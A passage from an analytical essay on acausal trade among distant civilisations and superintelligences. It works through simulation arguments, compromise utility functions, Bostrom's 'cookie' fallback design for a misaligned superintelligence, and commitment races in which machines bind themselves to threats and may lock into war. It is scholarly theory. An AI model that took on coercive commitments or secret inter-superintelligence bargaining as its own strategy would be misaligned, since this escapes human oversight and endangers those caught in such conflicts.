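A civilisation that wants to know which others exist might simulate their histories. If many civilisations do this, ours may be one of the simulated histories. Tallinn bases this on Bostrom's argument that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed historical simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to run many, or we are almost certainly in one. Tallinn finds the first two unlikely, partly because even a superintelligence may need simulations to predict events. Simulated people could easily be the majority, since Bostrom estimates that a planet-sized computer could simulate all of human history in a tiny fraction of a second.

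The time at which we live may be further evidence, because Tallinn's branching search concentrates on the period just before a superintelligence appears. The strength of this evidence depends on the assumptions already discussed. In the earlier ten-stage example, the branching search and the eight separate histories each contain eight final stages, but the search has a total of only 21 stages, while the separate histories have 80. SIA favours neither arrangement, because both contain the same number of observers at the final stage. If every stage has equally many observers and all of them are in the reference class, SSA favours the branching search by almost four to one.

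*Our Reality* claims more specifically that an expanding superintelligence is simulating us to learn about its future rivals. It cites the empty sky as evidence, since a species would be worth studying only if no aliens interfered with it. It also cites the amount of suffering in history, since a superintelligence with an alien goal might not care about suffering, and argues that history lacks the satisfying plot one would expect of a simulation made for entertainment. These observations would also be unsurprising in an unsimulated world, so they are stronger evidence against other reasons for simulating us than for our being in a simulation.

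In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Davidson argues that the simulation's original purpose may not matter, because whoever ran it could sell the results to acausal traders.

Commenters on both posts made several objections:

- **Acausal trade might not happen.** One reply to Davidson points out that decision theory has no agreed formal solution from which to derive it. The simulators might also use a theory that rejects it, want nothing we could offer, or find the costs too high. Another commenter answers that only some powerful agents need to accept it, and that simulation gives even causal decision theorists a reason to trade.
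- **The simulation might come too late.** People could run simulations for other purposes after everyone had settled their trades, or when too few resources remained for trade to matter.
- **The simulators might have other aims.** One commenter on *Our Reality* suggests a civilisation trying to solve philosophy, which lets others work independently in case its own approach has a blind spot.
- **Our world might be too detailed.** Another commenter expects simulators to run far more simple worlds than complex ones, and to choose physical laws that suit their purpose. We should then expect to find ourselves in a much simpler world than ours. A possible answer is that the detail is mostly missing and appears only when someone looks.

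*Our Reality* itself lists further reasons for doubt. An efficient simulation might predict what a species would do without containing any conscious observers, in which case no observer could be inside it. And if the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many observers like us both inside and outside simulations. It is then unclear what "we are probably in a simulation" means, for the same reason that it was unclear what share of infinitely many civilisations belonged to each type.

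### What simulated surroundings reveal

If a civilisation is in a simulation, its surroundings show what the simulators put there. The Center found that adding simulations to its model made little difference to whether we should expect to be alone. But when it modelled simulations meant to study other civilisations, the simulated civilisations matched the real population. Real simulators would have to work from their own estimates, with all the errors that simulation can introduce.

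The empty sky would be especially poor evidence. Suppose an unsimulated civilisation would see an empty sky one time in 1,000 if civilisations were common, and every time if they were rare. Seeing an empty sky would then shift even odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of their being rare. But suppose that, whether civilisations are common or rare, half of those in our position are simulated, and the simulators always leave the sky empty. Under SSA, an empty sky would then shift the odds to only about 2 to 1. The upper limit in Finnveden's estimate, which depends on nobody having reached us, would also be far weaker.

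A civilisation that is probably simulated would also learn less from its own values. When a civilisation that cared about distant suffering treated itself as a random draw from all civilisations, its estimate of the proportion of others sharing that concern rose from 50 to 67 per cent. If it is 90 per cent likely to be simulated, and the simulators chose its values from guesses unrelated to the real population, the estimate should rise only to about 52 per cent. If the simulators' guesses are accurate, it can still rise to 67 per cent. A simulated civilisation can't check whether they are, because all its evidence comes from the simulators.

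One commenter on *Our Reality* is more optimistic, comparing simulations to science fiction. A typical story changes one or two features of its author's world and keeps the rest, so a reader on another planet who assumed that any given feature was real would usually be right. Another commenter replies that stories and games also share unrealistic features that make them work as stories and games. We have never seen the kind of simulation in question, so we don't know what features such simulations tend to share. For a trader, the most likely distortion is in the choice of species. If simulators run more simulations of species whose future is hard to predict, as *Our Reality* expects, those species will be over-represented among simulated civilisations even if each simulation is accurate.

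Some commenters think none of this should change what anyone does. One argues that all the instances of a mind within one world act together to shape that world, so nobody should count the world again for each instance or ask which instance they are. Anthropic decision theory leads to a similar policy. Suppose a civilisation has one unsimulated instance that controls a galaxy and a thousand simulated ones that control nothing outside their computers. All of them will estimate the population of distant agents the same way and adopt the same rule for helping them. The rule directs real resources only when the unsimulated instance follows it, so they should all base it on what the evidence would mean if they were unsimulated.

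Tallinn reaches the same conclusion and compares our position to that of someone who believes he is Napoleon. Most people who believe this are in mental institutions, but he should still act as Napoleon would, because his actions matter enormously if he is right. Tallinn adds that the simulated instances matter too, since the simulators presumably intend to use the results. If those instances adopt a generous rule, the simulators may conclude that civilisations like the simulated ones are worth trading with.

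This advice assumes that an unsimulated instance exists. Another commenter on *Our Reality* notes that simulators may explore possible species that never evolved anywhere, unless the universe is so large that everything possible happens. Such a species has no real galaxy in which to apply its rule, and its generosity could mislead the simulators about who exists. But it has the same kind of evidence as a species that did evolve, so it can't adopt a different rule for this case.

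## How much to give when a partner may not exist

A civilisation that has estimated who else exists must still decide how much to give up for them. It gives something up with each favour, whether or not the intended partner exists, but it benefits only if real partners do something similar in return.

### The double decrease

Suppose two agents live out of each other's reach, and each can do the other a favour of any size x. The giver loses x²/2, so each further unit takes more from the giver than the last. The recipient gains bx, where b is the benefit per unit. The agents reason identically, so if both exist, they give the same amount. Each knows that it exists and thinks the other exists with probability p.

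An agent that gives x can expect to receive pbx, so its expected surplus is

pbx − x²/2.

By giving one more unit, the agent gains pb and loses x, so it should increase the favour until x = pb. Its surplus is then p²b²/2.

If b is 1 and each agent is certain that the other exists, each gives 1 unit and gains a surplus of 0.5. If p falls to 0.1, each gives only 0.1 units and the expected surplus falls to 0.005. A tenfold drop in probability therefore cuts the expected surplus a hundredfold. Treutlein credits Armstrong with observing this effect, known as the "double decrease". A partner that is less likely to exist is less likely to give anything, and if it does exist it gives less, because it is just as unsure that we exist.

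Mistakes about p also reduce the surplus, and in this model using double the correct probability does more harm than using half of it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.1 but both agents use 0.2. Each then gives 0.2 units, loses 0.02 by giving, and receives 0.02 on average, so the whole surplus disappears. If both use 0.05 instead, they keep three-quarters of it.

Imperfect correlation reduces the best favour just as doubt about existence does. Suppose that giving x raises the amount an agent should expect from an existing partner by only cx, where c is between 0 and 1. The best favour is then pcb and the surplus is p²c²b²/2. A partner that exists with probability 0.5 and has a correlation of 0.2 is worth the same as a perfectly correlated partner that exists with probability 0.1. A trader therefore gains little from an excellent estimate of who exists if it has only a vague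 idea of how they decide.

### Favours for many possible partners

A large universe offers many possible partners, but whether their number makes up for the low probability that each exists depends on the kind of favour. Suppose an agent has ten possible partners that all reason as it does, and each exists with probability 0.1. With b equal to 1, the results are as follows.

| Kind of favour | Best amount to give | Expected surplus |
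|---|---|---|
| Separate favours, with costs that depend on the total given | 0.1 in total | 0.005 |
| Separate favours, each with its own cost | 0.1 to each partner | 0.05 |
| One favour that benefits all ten | 1 | 0.5 |

Ten doubtful partners are worth no more than one if the favours compete for the same resources, but the surpluses add up if each favour draws on different resources. A single favour that benefits everyone does far better. The agent can expect one of the ten to exist and provide the same favour, so the result is the same as with one partner that certainly exists.

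This also affects how precisely a trader should aim its favours. Suppose, as before, that a general favour is worth a tenth as much to each recipient as a targeted one. The surplus is proportional to b², so with one possible partner the general favour produces a hundredth of the surplus. If it reaches N equally likely partners, its surplus rises by a factor of N², so it produces more than the targeted favour once it reaches more than ten partners.

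Oesterheld gives a simpler calculation for a population of n perfectly correlated agents. Each can either produce some amount of value for itself or help k others, chosen at random. If everyone helps, each agent can expect help from k others, however large n is. An agent that could produce 10 units for itself should prefer to give 4 units each to three strangers, since it can expect 12 in return. Its own goals get no priority over those of the other cooperators.

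### A common goal for all cooperators

The agents in these examples are all in the same position, so each can easily work out what the others will do. It is harder when they own different things and have different tastes. One of Oesterheld's examples has three players who share cake without communicating:

- The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, and has one cake of each.
- The second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and has three vanilla cakes.
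- The third likes both equally, and has one strawberry cake.

If we count each player's less preferred flavour as 1 unit of utility per cake, they start with 3, 3 and 1 units. One way of sharing the cakes gives them 5, 4 and 2. Another gives them 4, 8 and 2. Everyone gains either way, but the first player prefers the first split and the second player prefers the second. Players who know only that they think alike can't tell which split they will all choose.

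Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators adopt a compromise utility function and that each maximise it locally. He requires the compromise to rank one prospect at least as high as another whenever every cooperator does. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi shows that any compromise meeting this condition is a weighted sum of the cooperators' utility functions. If each cooperator's utility is a sum of contributions from separate places, each can maximise the compromise locally without knowing exactly what the others are doing.

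The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but agents do worse if they all favour their own goals. Suppose two agents can each either take 1 unit for themselves or give the other 1.5. If each counts its own goals double, both take the 1 unit, whereas with equal weights both give and each gets 1.5.

Equal weights mean little, however, until the agents choose a scale for each utility function. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 doesn't change what it would choose, but gives it 100 times as much influence on the sum. One way to fix the scale is to set each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Oesterheld objects that this can be very unfair. Suppose one agent cares mainly about something that is hardly ever attainable, while another divides all outcomes into good and bad and can usually get a good one. Most actions could add a lot to the second agent's score and almost nothing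 to the first's, so the compromise would nearly always favor the second.

Another method rescales the utility functions so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld considers this promising, but Treutlein gives a case in which it leaves one player worse off. Two players start with 0 units each, and the other possible outcomes are (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Both players' utilities already have the same variance, so the method adds them without rescaling and selects (−1, 3), which has the highest total. The first player loses 1 unit and has no reason to take part. The case is extreme because the first player starts with its best outcome, so no compromise could help it.

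Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise, perhaps adjusted for the resources each contributes. This still requires comparing different agents' utilities, but a mistake in the comparison would only divide the gains unevenly, whereas the other methods can leave someone with a loss. It is less clear what to measure the gains against, since the alternative to full cooperation might be no cooperation at all or cooperation among everyone except the agent in question.

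Such weights may not exist. In the cake example, any set of weights gives all the strawberry cake to the player whose weighted utility gains most from it, and the same goes for the vanilla. With two flavours and three players, someone gets nothing unless there is an exact tie. Treutlein therefore prefers to choose the outcome directly with a bargaining rule and work out the weights afterwards.

The weights also depend on what the agents know when they set them. Oesterheld describes two agents who will each control part of a distant cake machine but don't yet know which flavour it makes. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Each will be able to send itself one cake or send the other 1.2 cakes. If they agree beforehand to weight their utilities equally, all the cake will go to whoever prefers the flavour. With even odds on the flavour, each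 can expect 2.2 units of utility, compared with 1.5 if they both keep their own cake. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover would do better to withdraw. Oesterheld thinks agents should commit themselves to the original weights before they learn anything like this.

If every cooperator adopts the same compromise, an agent's own values have very little effect on what it should do. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* argues that those values are mainly one sample from which to infer the values of others. On this view, an agent should act on its estimate of how values and resources are distributed everywhere, and on which values its own resources let it serve well.

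### Acting on a rough idea of others' values

Oesterheld acknowledges that how little we know about distant agents is a major obstacle to calculating a compromise, and that superrationality seems unable to settle, for example, whether a distant agent would want us to have the death penalty. But he argues that a cooperator can do useful things without knowing the answers to such questions.

A civilisation can take some actions without yet knowing others' values, as long as someone will know them later. It can study what other cooperators are likely to want, or make sure that its wiser descendants will study this and act on what they find. Those descendants will then be able to serve the compromise, whatever it turns out to be.

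We can base other actions on the little we do know about distant agents' values. Distant civilisations almost certainly care less than we do about the Bible or the United States, but many probably care whether other agents get what they want. A civilisation may also be able to tell that its own values are extreme. For example, one that cares only about welfare can be fairly confident that most cooperators also care about other things, so it should give those things more attention.

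Oesterheld also suggests concentrating on values that many cooperators share. Suppose each of ten civilisations gives 30 per cent of its concern to knowledge and the rest to its own traditions. A unit of effort that promotes knowledge satisfies 0.3 units of concern in each civilisation, or 3 in total. The same effort spent on one civilisation's traditions satisfies only 0.7. Many local loyalties also have opponents elsewhere, so promoting them might not help the compromise at all.

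The case for shared values is weaker if a civilisation's concerns can't simply be summed. Some civilisations may care about knowledge only after their own traditions are secure, and others may care only about their traditions. Such civilisations would lose from a compromise that moved resources to shared concerns, and might have no reason to join it.

Uncertainty about what a group wants also reduces the group's influence, even if its weight is large. Suppose one group has a weight of 0.3 in the compromise, but we have only a 60 per cent chance of guessing correctly what it wants. A correct guess benefits the group by 10 units and a wrong one harms it by 8, so the expected benefit is 2.8 units, or 0.84 after weighting. Helping a group with a weight of only 0.1 whose wishes we know exactly would contribute 1 unit for the same effort, so we should help the second group.

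Some of Oesterheld's rules of thumb need even less information. A cooperator should give up a resource that is only mildly useful to it if the resource would be very useful to other common value systems. If cooperators are evenly divided on an issue, none of them should spend anything on it, because their efforts would cancel out. Before acting on a policy, a cooperator should ask whether cooperators with other values would plausibly have chosen the same one.

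These suggestions show that a cooperator can act despite its ignorance, but not that the gains are large. A favour based on a rough guess brings less benefit per unit, and in the two-agent model, halving the benefit per unit cuts the surplus to a quarter.

### Bargaining with agents of unknown type

Treutlein models gains and uncertainty together. Each player is a civilisation in its own universe, and chance assigns its type. All players know how many players there are and the probability of every combination of types, but each observes only its own type, t. It uses this information to calculate p(t′ | t), its probability that any given other player is of type t′.

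Standard game theory predicts no cooperation here. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every player does the best it can while treating the others' actions as fixed. Since no player can affect any other, each serves its own values. Treutlein instead uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which players treat their own actions as evidence about what the others do. Any action a player takes must have the highest expected utility when each option is evaluated on the assumption that the player takes it.

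Cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium, but so can many other outcomes. Treutlein proves that any outcome qualifies if every type likes it at least as much as the outcome in which all serve themselves. Such an outcome is stable if players believe that, if anyone departs from it, the others will have reverted to serving themselves. The theorem shows that these beliefs are consistent, not that agents have good reason to hold them, and it doesn't select one compromise from the many that qualify. To select one, Treutlein tentatively favours the Nash bargaining solution, partly because it is simple enough for many civilisations to discover.

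When there are many players, a proposed compromise benefits type t if

Σ p(t′ | t) × (gain from type t′) > p(t | t) × (loss from type t),

where the sum covers every type except t. The gain is how much more a player of type t′ does for type t under the compromise. The loss is how much less each player of type t does for its own values.

In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two types of player. Each player can produce 2 units for each type, or 3 units for its own type and none for the other. If there are only two players, and each thinks the other is equally likely to be either type, selfishness is better even when their decisions are perfectly correlated. A player gets 4 units if both cooperate, but expects 4.5 if both are selfish, with 3 from itself and an average of 1.5 from the other player. With ten other players, a player expects 22 units if everyone cooperates and 18 if everyone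 is selfish. The two options are equal when there are two other players, and beyond a handful of players the exact number hardly matters.

A player's beliefs about the others' types matter however many players there are. In a large population, a player in this example expects to gain from cooperation only if it thinks that more than a third of the others are of the other type. If it thinks that only a quarter are, it expects an average of 2 units from each of the others under cooperation and 2.25 under selfishness.

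The strength of the correlations matters in a similar way. Suppose the two types are equally common and a player's decision determines what its own type does, but raises the other type's probability of cooperating by only c. Cooperation is worthwhile only if c is above one half. Halving both correlations would halve both the gains and the losses, so the comparison between them would stay the same. This differs from the model with two agents, where the giver is certain to bear the full loss. The result also supports DiGiovanni's objection about unequal correlations, since a larger population would not change the threshold.

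Treutlein uses the same framework to test the double decrease. Two types have equal resources, and each can divide its share between its own goal and the other's. The gains from trade depend on how quickly returns diminish. The table gives these gains as a percentage of what each type would achieve without trade, calculated from Treutlein's formulas. The last two columns assume that utility grows with the logarithm of resources and that each player has either 100 units or a billion.

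| Probability that another player is of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, 100 units | Logarithmic, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

The gains shrink very quickly with square-root returns. They shrink more slowly with logarithmic returns, especially when players are rich, because a rich player can do most of what another type wants with a tiny fraction of its resources.

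How much to give also depends on the shape of the returns. With logarithmic returns, each type should spend on the other in proportion to the other's probability, so a type with a probability of 10 per cent gets 10 per cent of the resources. With square-root returns, spending should be in proportion to the square of the probability, and the same type gets only 1.2 per cent.

Rarity doesn't prevent trade in this model. In another of Treutlein's examples, three-quarters of players are of one type and a quarter of the other, and everyone agrees on these figures. With square-root returns, the common type gains about 23 per cent and the rare type about 56 per cent. The gains shrink when the types disagree about these figures, each thinking its own kind is more common than the other type thinks it is.

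As in the earlier example of distant suffering, an agent that treats itself as a random draw may reasonably raise its probability that another player shares its values from a half to two-thirds. If both types do this, neither has made a mistake, but the gains with square-root returns fall from 41 to 12 per cent.

Even when a compromise benefits everyone, some agents may do better by leaving others out. In an example with three players, the Nash bargaining solution gives them about 4.3, 4.3 and 5.7 units, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The third player gains the most from the compromise while still serving only itself, because it has no efficient way of helping the others.

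Trade can also harm those it leaves out. In another example, three players who each pursue their own goals get 5, 5 and 15 units. The first two can raise their shares to 8 each by pursuing a shared goal, but this reduces the third player's share to 5. No arrangement gives the third player its original 15 and the others 8 each. An agent that works out who might trade with it should therefore also consider which others might trade among themselves.

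### When nobody knows how common other civilisations are

The number of cooperators matters more when a job needs doing only once. In a puzzle that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, twenty people each decide whether to send a telegram. If exactly five do, those five win a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody wins. If all twenty think alike, their best plan is for each to send a telegram with probability one in four, which succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. If they wrongly believed there were forty players, each would use a probability of one in eight, and their chance of success would fall to about 6 per cent. Agents who want a proof of some theorem to exist somewhere have a similar problem, because they don't know how many others are already working on one.

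Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, considers how to design a goal that leads to trade whether other superintelligences are common or extremely rare. He proposes a fallback for people who must build a superintelligence before they know how to give it their own values. They could make it want something that distant superintelligences can provide using very few resources. In return, it would give those superintelligences influence over what it does, and some of them might use this influence to benefit its makers.

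Bostrom calls the cheap object a "cookie". It might be a particular data file of one megabyte, which the superintelligence wants to exist in every Hubble volume, a region roughly the size of the observable universe. He combines this wish with the superintelligence's main goal in a formula that is approximately

U = U₁(1 + γU₂),

where U₁ measures success at the main goal, U₂ is the fraction of regions with a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the superintelligence controls 10¹¹ galaxies. If trade would put cookies in 1 per cent of regions, it should be willing to give up about 10⁸ galaxies in exchange. (Bostrom gives 10⁹, ten times what his formula implies.)

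This design fails if superintelligences are extremely rare. If only one region in 10²⁰⁰ contains one, all of them together can raise U₂ by no more than 10⁻²⁰⁰. The superintelligence would value that increase at 10⁻¹⁹⁰ galaxies, far less than a single atom, so it would offer nothing.

Bostrom could avoid this by defining U₂ as the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie, which can range from 0 to 1 however rare they are. But a superintelligence could then gain influence by copying itself. If there were 100 of them and one made 900 copies, it and its copies would make up about 90 per cent of the population. Others would have reason to copy themselves too, and together they might use as many resources as the influence was worth.

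Counting only superintelligences that arose independently would remove the reward for copying, but not the reward for preventing others from arising. Bostrom suggests also excluding any that the superintelligence could have affected, including any it could have prevented from existing. This slightly increases the chance that nobody is left to trade with.

Too many partners would also be a problem. Suppose the influence on offer is worth a million units and each cookie takes one unit to make. If a thousand superintelligences each make one, they use up 0.1 per cent of what they receive. If a million do, they use up all of it. Counting only those within a fixed distance would not solve this, because nobody knows how many that would include.

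Bostrom suggests counting the N closest superintelligences, where closeness could include similarity as well as distance. If N is a thousand, cookies would require 0.1 per cent of the influence on offer, whether the nearest thousand were in neighbouring regions or extremely far apart. The builders would have to define closeness but not estimate density. Bostrom adds an exclusivity clause so that the superintelligence can't rely on cookies made for others.

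He also describes an idea that does not work. The builders might want to trade only with superintelligences whose makers resembled humans, since these would be more likely to have friendly values. They could define the cookie as a file containing the human genome. A superintelligence built by a very similar species could find the recipe in its makers' DNA, while others would have to search hopelessly through all possible genomes.

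If the universe is small or sparsely populated, nobody else has our genome, so nobody can make the cookie. If it is large enough for others to have our genome, it also contains civilisations with almost every other plausible genome. Some of these civilisations will have built superintelligences that want their makers' genomes as cookies. An unrelated superintelligence could then make nearly any plausible genome and expect it to satisfy somebody.

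In a simplified model where civilisations' genomes are random draws from a set of equally likely possibilities, the chance that some other civilisation shares our genome is almost the same as the chance that a randomly picked genome belongs to some civilisation. So no density of civilisations in this model would make the cookie easy for our relatives to find while leaving strangers unable to find a partner by guessing.

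### If no single distribution is justified

Everything so far assumes that a trader can settle on one probability for each possibility. If the trader uses expected values, uncertainty about the probability itself makes no difference. In the two-agent model, a trader who is sure that p is 0.1 gives 0.1 units, and so does one who thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, because the average is the same.

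A rival view is that the evidence about distant agents is too thin to support any single distribution, or even an average of several. On this view, the trader should keep every distribution that its evidence allows, which philosophers call having imprecise probabilities. For example, a civilisation that has never observed another might conclude only that p lies between 0.001 and 0.3.

Such a trader needs a different decision rule. One rule excludes an option only if some alternative does better under every distribution in the set. With b equal to 1, this rule excludes giving nothing and giving more than 0.3 units. It permits every amount from 0.001 to 0.3 units, a 300-fold range. A more cautious rule chooses the option with the best worst case. Under that rule, the trader gives 0.001 units, for a guaranteed expected surplus of only 0.0000005.

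The trader may not even know whether a favour does more good than harm. Suppose a favour benefits each member of one group of cooperators by 1 unit and harms each of the others by 1 unit, and the first group could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent of the total. The average effect per cooperator is then between −0.4 and +0.4 units. Philosophers call this inability to tell whether an action would make things better or worse overall "cluelessness".

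Cluelessness is different from thinking that the good and bad effects balance exactly. Suppose the trader could add a bonus worth 0.01 units to everyone. Someone who had put the first group at exactly 50 per cent would now favour acting, because the expected effect would rise from zero to 0.01. The clueless trader would put the expected effect between −0.39 and +0.41, so it still couldn't tell whether to act. It would need evidence that narrowed the range, or a favour with fewer opponents.

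Supporters of single distributions can reply that the trader has to choose some amount, and that in choosing it treats some probabilities as more reasonable than others. If it gives 0.05 units in the two-agent model, it acts as if p were 0.05. Defenders of imprecision can accept this but deny that the choice shows what the trader believes, or that giving 0.1 would have been irrational.

The freedom to choose is awkward for acausal trade, however, because each agent's decision is meant to be evidence about the others'. If a rule permits giving anything from 0.001 to 0.3 units, a trader that follows it can't infer from the rule alone how much a similar partner will give. For that, the partners would also have to choose within the range in similar ways. They might all pick the midpoint, but that is about 0.15 units on a linear scale and about 0.017 on a logarithmic one.

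Oesterheld's advice to learn more before acting withstands this criticism better than most. If research takes few resources and the trader can ignore the results, it should look worthwhile under any distribution that gives a reasonable chance of finding something useful. But a trader who doubts every distribution may also doubt that its descendants will make good use of what they learn, and research doesn't remove that doubt. Favours based on widely shared values are safer than favours for a particular group, provided that supporters outnumber opponents across the whole range of distributions. Norms that many civilisations could work out for themselves might replace some of the missing estimates.

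## How learning about others changes the trade

A trader that studies distant agents learns more about which ones exist and what they want. But studying them can remove its reason to help them, or let them exploit it. An evidential decision theorist can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose only if it doesn't already know what they choose. Oesterheld calls this "lack of knowledge is evidential power", adapting a remark by Paul Almond.

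### Learning what a partner will do

Suppose Alice and Bob can each keep 1 unit or give it up so that the other gains 3. Each gets 3 if both give and 1 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the other gets 4.

*What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* works out what Alice should do if she isn't sure that Bob's decision is linked to hers. With these payoffs, she should give if she thinks the chance that they are bound to choose alike is more than one in three. What she expects Bob to do if there is no link doesn't affect this threshold, because his gift adds 3 units to her total whether she gives or keeps. If an agent got 5 units instead of 4 by keeping while the other gave, the threshold would depend on that expectation and would be between a third and a half.

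Say Alice thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a link, and that an unlinked Bob is equally likely to give or keep. Bob then gives with probability 0.8 if she gives and 0.2 if she keeps. She can expect 2.4 units from giving and 1.6 from keeping, so she gives.

Now suppose Bob chooses first and leaves his answer in an envelope that Alice can open. If he gave, she gets 3 by giving and 4 by keeping. If he kept, she gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. An evidential Alice therefore keeps her unit whatever she reads. Oesterheld makes the same point about the donation game, where players who hear that everyone else cooperated should all defect. If Bob expects Alice to open the envelope, he can predict that she will keep, so he keeps too. Each ends up with 1 unit instead of the 2.4 they could have expected.

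Less reliable information does less damage to the trade. Suppose Alice gets only a forecast of Bob's choice. If such forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time, giving still raises her probability that Bob gives by 44 percentage points, which is more than the 33 she needs, so she gives. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, the increase is only 28 points, and she keeps.

Learning whether a partner exists instead raises the expected surplus from trade. In the earlier model, two agents each think the other exists with probability 0.1, so each gives 0.1 units and expects a surplus of 0.005. If they could find out before deciding, each would give 1 unit to a partner that existed and nothing otherwise, which would raise the expected surplus tenfold to 0.05. Learning what a partner values also helps, because it makes favours more useful.

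A civilisation that simulates others to estimate which ones exist may also learn whether they cooperate. If it simulated 1,000 civilisations and recorded how many decided to cooperate, it would learn almost nothing more from its own decision, like the embezzler in Neal's example who has watched 1,000 similar people. An evidential trader therefore has a reason, besides saving computing power, to stop each simulation before the civilisation decides whether to trade. It would then have to estimate willingness to reciprocate from less direct signs, and the more reliable those signs were, the less evidence its own choice would add.

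Trade through mutual prediction requires the same knowledge that weakens the evidential argument. If Bob can predict that Alice will give if the envelope shows that he gave and keep otherwise, he gets 3 by giving and 1 by keeping, so he has a reason to give even if they reason quite differently. But Alice must still give after reading that he gave, when she could get 4 by keeping.

### Keeping to an earlier policy

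An updateless Alice would give, because she follows the policy that looked best before she opened the envelope. If Bob can predict her, a policy of matching his choice gets her 3 units, while always keeping gets her 1.

Someone following such a policy still uses information. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who bites into an apple and finds it foul. An updateless person throws it away, like anyone else, because she would have planned to. Her behaviour differs only in unusual cases, such as when planning to act on the news would have made the news worse.

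Oesterheld's main argument for updatelessness is that an agent who foresees such cases would benefit from committing in advance. This argument doesn't apply to an agent who has already learned what its partner did without having committed. There are arguments that it should still act as if it had, but Oesterheld considers them more complicated and less well established.

An updateless agent must also decide how much of its knowledge to set aside. In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, Ngo suggests that this question is closely related to how far civilisations should converge on the same weights for different parts of the multiverse. Civilisations that set aside their knowledge of which universe they are in share much of the same ignorance, so they are more likely to agree. But the more knowledge an agent sets aside, the more it may have to sacrifice for possibilities that its evidence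 rules out, as the player in counterfactual mugging does.

### Commitment races

Knowledge can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents give in to a credible threat if resisting would leave them worse off, even if the threat was made only because they were likely to do so. An agent that commits early can therefore exploit one that learns about the commitment before making its own.

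For example, suppose A and B can gain 10 units in total from a trade. Each claims a share, and if the claims add up to more than 10, both get nothing. A commits to claiming 8 without studying B. If B then simulates A and sees this commitment, B's best response is to claim 2. If B instead claimed 5 without simulating A, both would get nothing. A therefore commits to claiming 8 only because it expects B to find out.

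According to Kokotajlo, the agents' bargaining positions depend on what each has learned about the other's commitments by the time it makes its own, not on which commits earlier in time. A civilisation that lived billions of years before its partner could still be in the weaker position if it had simulated the partner's commitment before deciding on its own.

Agents in acausal trade can't bluff, because their partners predict them by examining how they think. Kokotajlo argues that this puts them under constant pressure to commit before thinking for long. Becoming updateless, the remedy for Alice's problem with the envelope, is like making many commitments at once, so it may itself be part of the race to commit early.

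If both agents rush to make commitments, those commitments can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two superintelligences that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

The two rules can differ considerably even in a simple case. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units of resources. A gets 1 unit of utility from each, while B gets 2 units of utility from each of the first five and has no use for more. The Nash solution gives them five each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6⅔ and B 3⅓, so that each gets two-thirds of the most utility it could have had. If A insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B on its Nash share, they demand 11⅔ units in total, so no division is acceptable to both, even though each asks only for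 what it considers fair.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each has an incentive to commit slightly earlier than the others. They may therefore commit before they are wise enough to choose good commitments.

Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo thinks machines might be different because they could bind themselves simply by changing their code, and some might be too strong for their victims to retaliate against. Concern for reputation might also restrain them less. Kokotajlo thinks commitment races might be a serious problem, especially if acausal trade is possible.

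### Avoiding exploitation and deadlock

An obvious defence is to decide on one's commitments before simulating anyone else. If B has already settled on claiming 5, A gains nothing by claiming 8. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that this made it easy for a superintelligence to resist such pressure. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster.

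Refusing to learn about the other agent is also a poor way to prevent clashes. In the last example, A and B could each choose a bargaining rule knowing nothing about the other and still together demand more than there is to divide.

Refusing only some of the time would limit the damage. Suppose B thinks that A's fair share is 5 units of resources, but A claims 6⅔. B could commit to accepting A's claim with a probability just under three-quarters. A could then expect slightly less than 5 units, so it would gain nothing by inflating its claim. If A honestly disagreed about what was fair, the trade would still go ahead nearly three-quarters of the time.

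Commitments could also be provisional for a fixed period, so that agents could withdraw them after learning what others had committed to. But everyone would have to keep to the waiting period, and civilisations that never meet can't enforce it. They would have to rely on predicting that others would wait.

Another approach uses safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, however it turned out. For example, two rivals might agree to accept the result of an accurate simulation of the war they would have fought. The winner would get the same prize without either side destroying anything, and the rivals wouldn't need to agree on what was fair.

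*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) proposes studying what could prevent agents from adopting such improvements and how to keep the option open. For instance, an agent that had irrevocably committed to fighting a real war could not accept a simulated one instead. An early commitment is therefore less dangerous if it allows the agent to replace a destructive conflict with a harmless substitute.

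A trader could also study which species evolve and what they value, choose its bargaining policy, and only then look at what others have committed to. The two kinds of information may be hard to separate in practice, since a history detailed enough to show that a civilisation would reciprocate may also show the terms it would insist on.

### Free-riding on a sample

Traders who study only a sample of civilisations also have to deal with free-riders. The answer suggested in the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* was that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each has about a million observers who can reward it for being generous. The suggestion leaves open whether civilisations could reach that arrangement.

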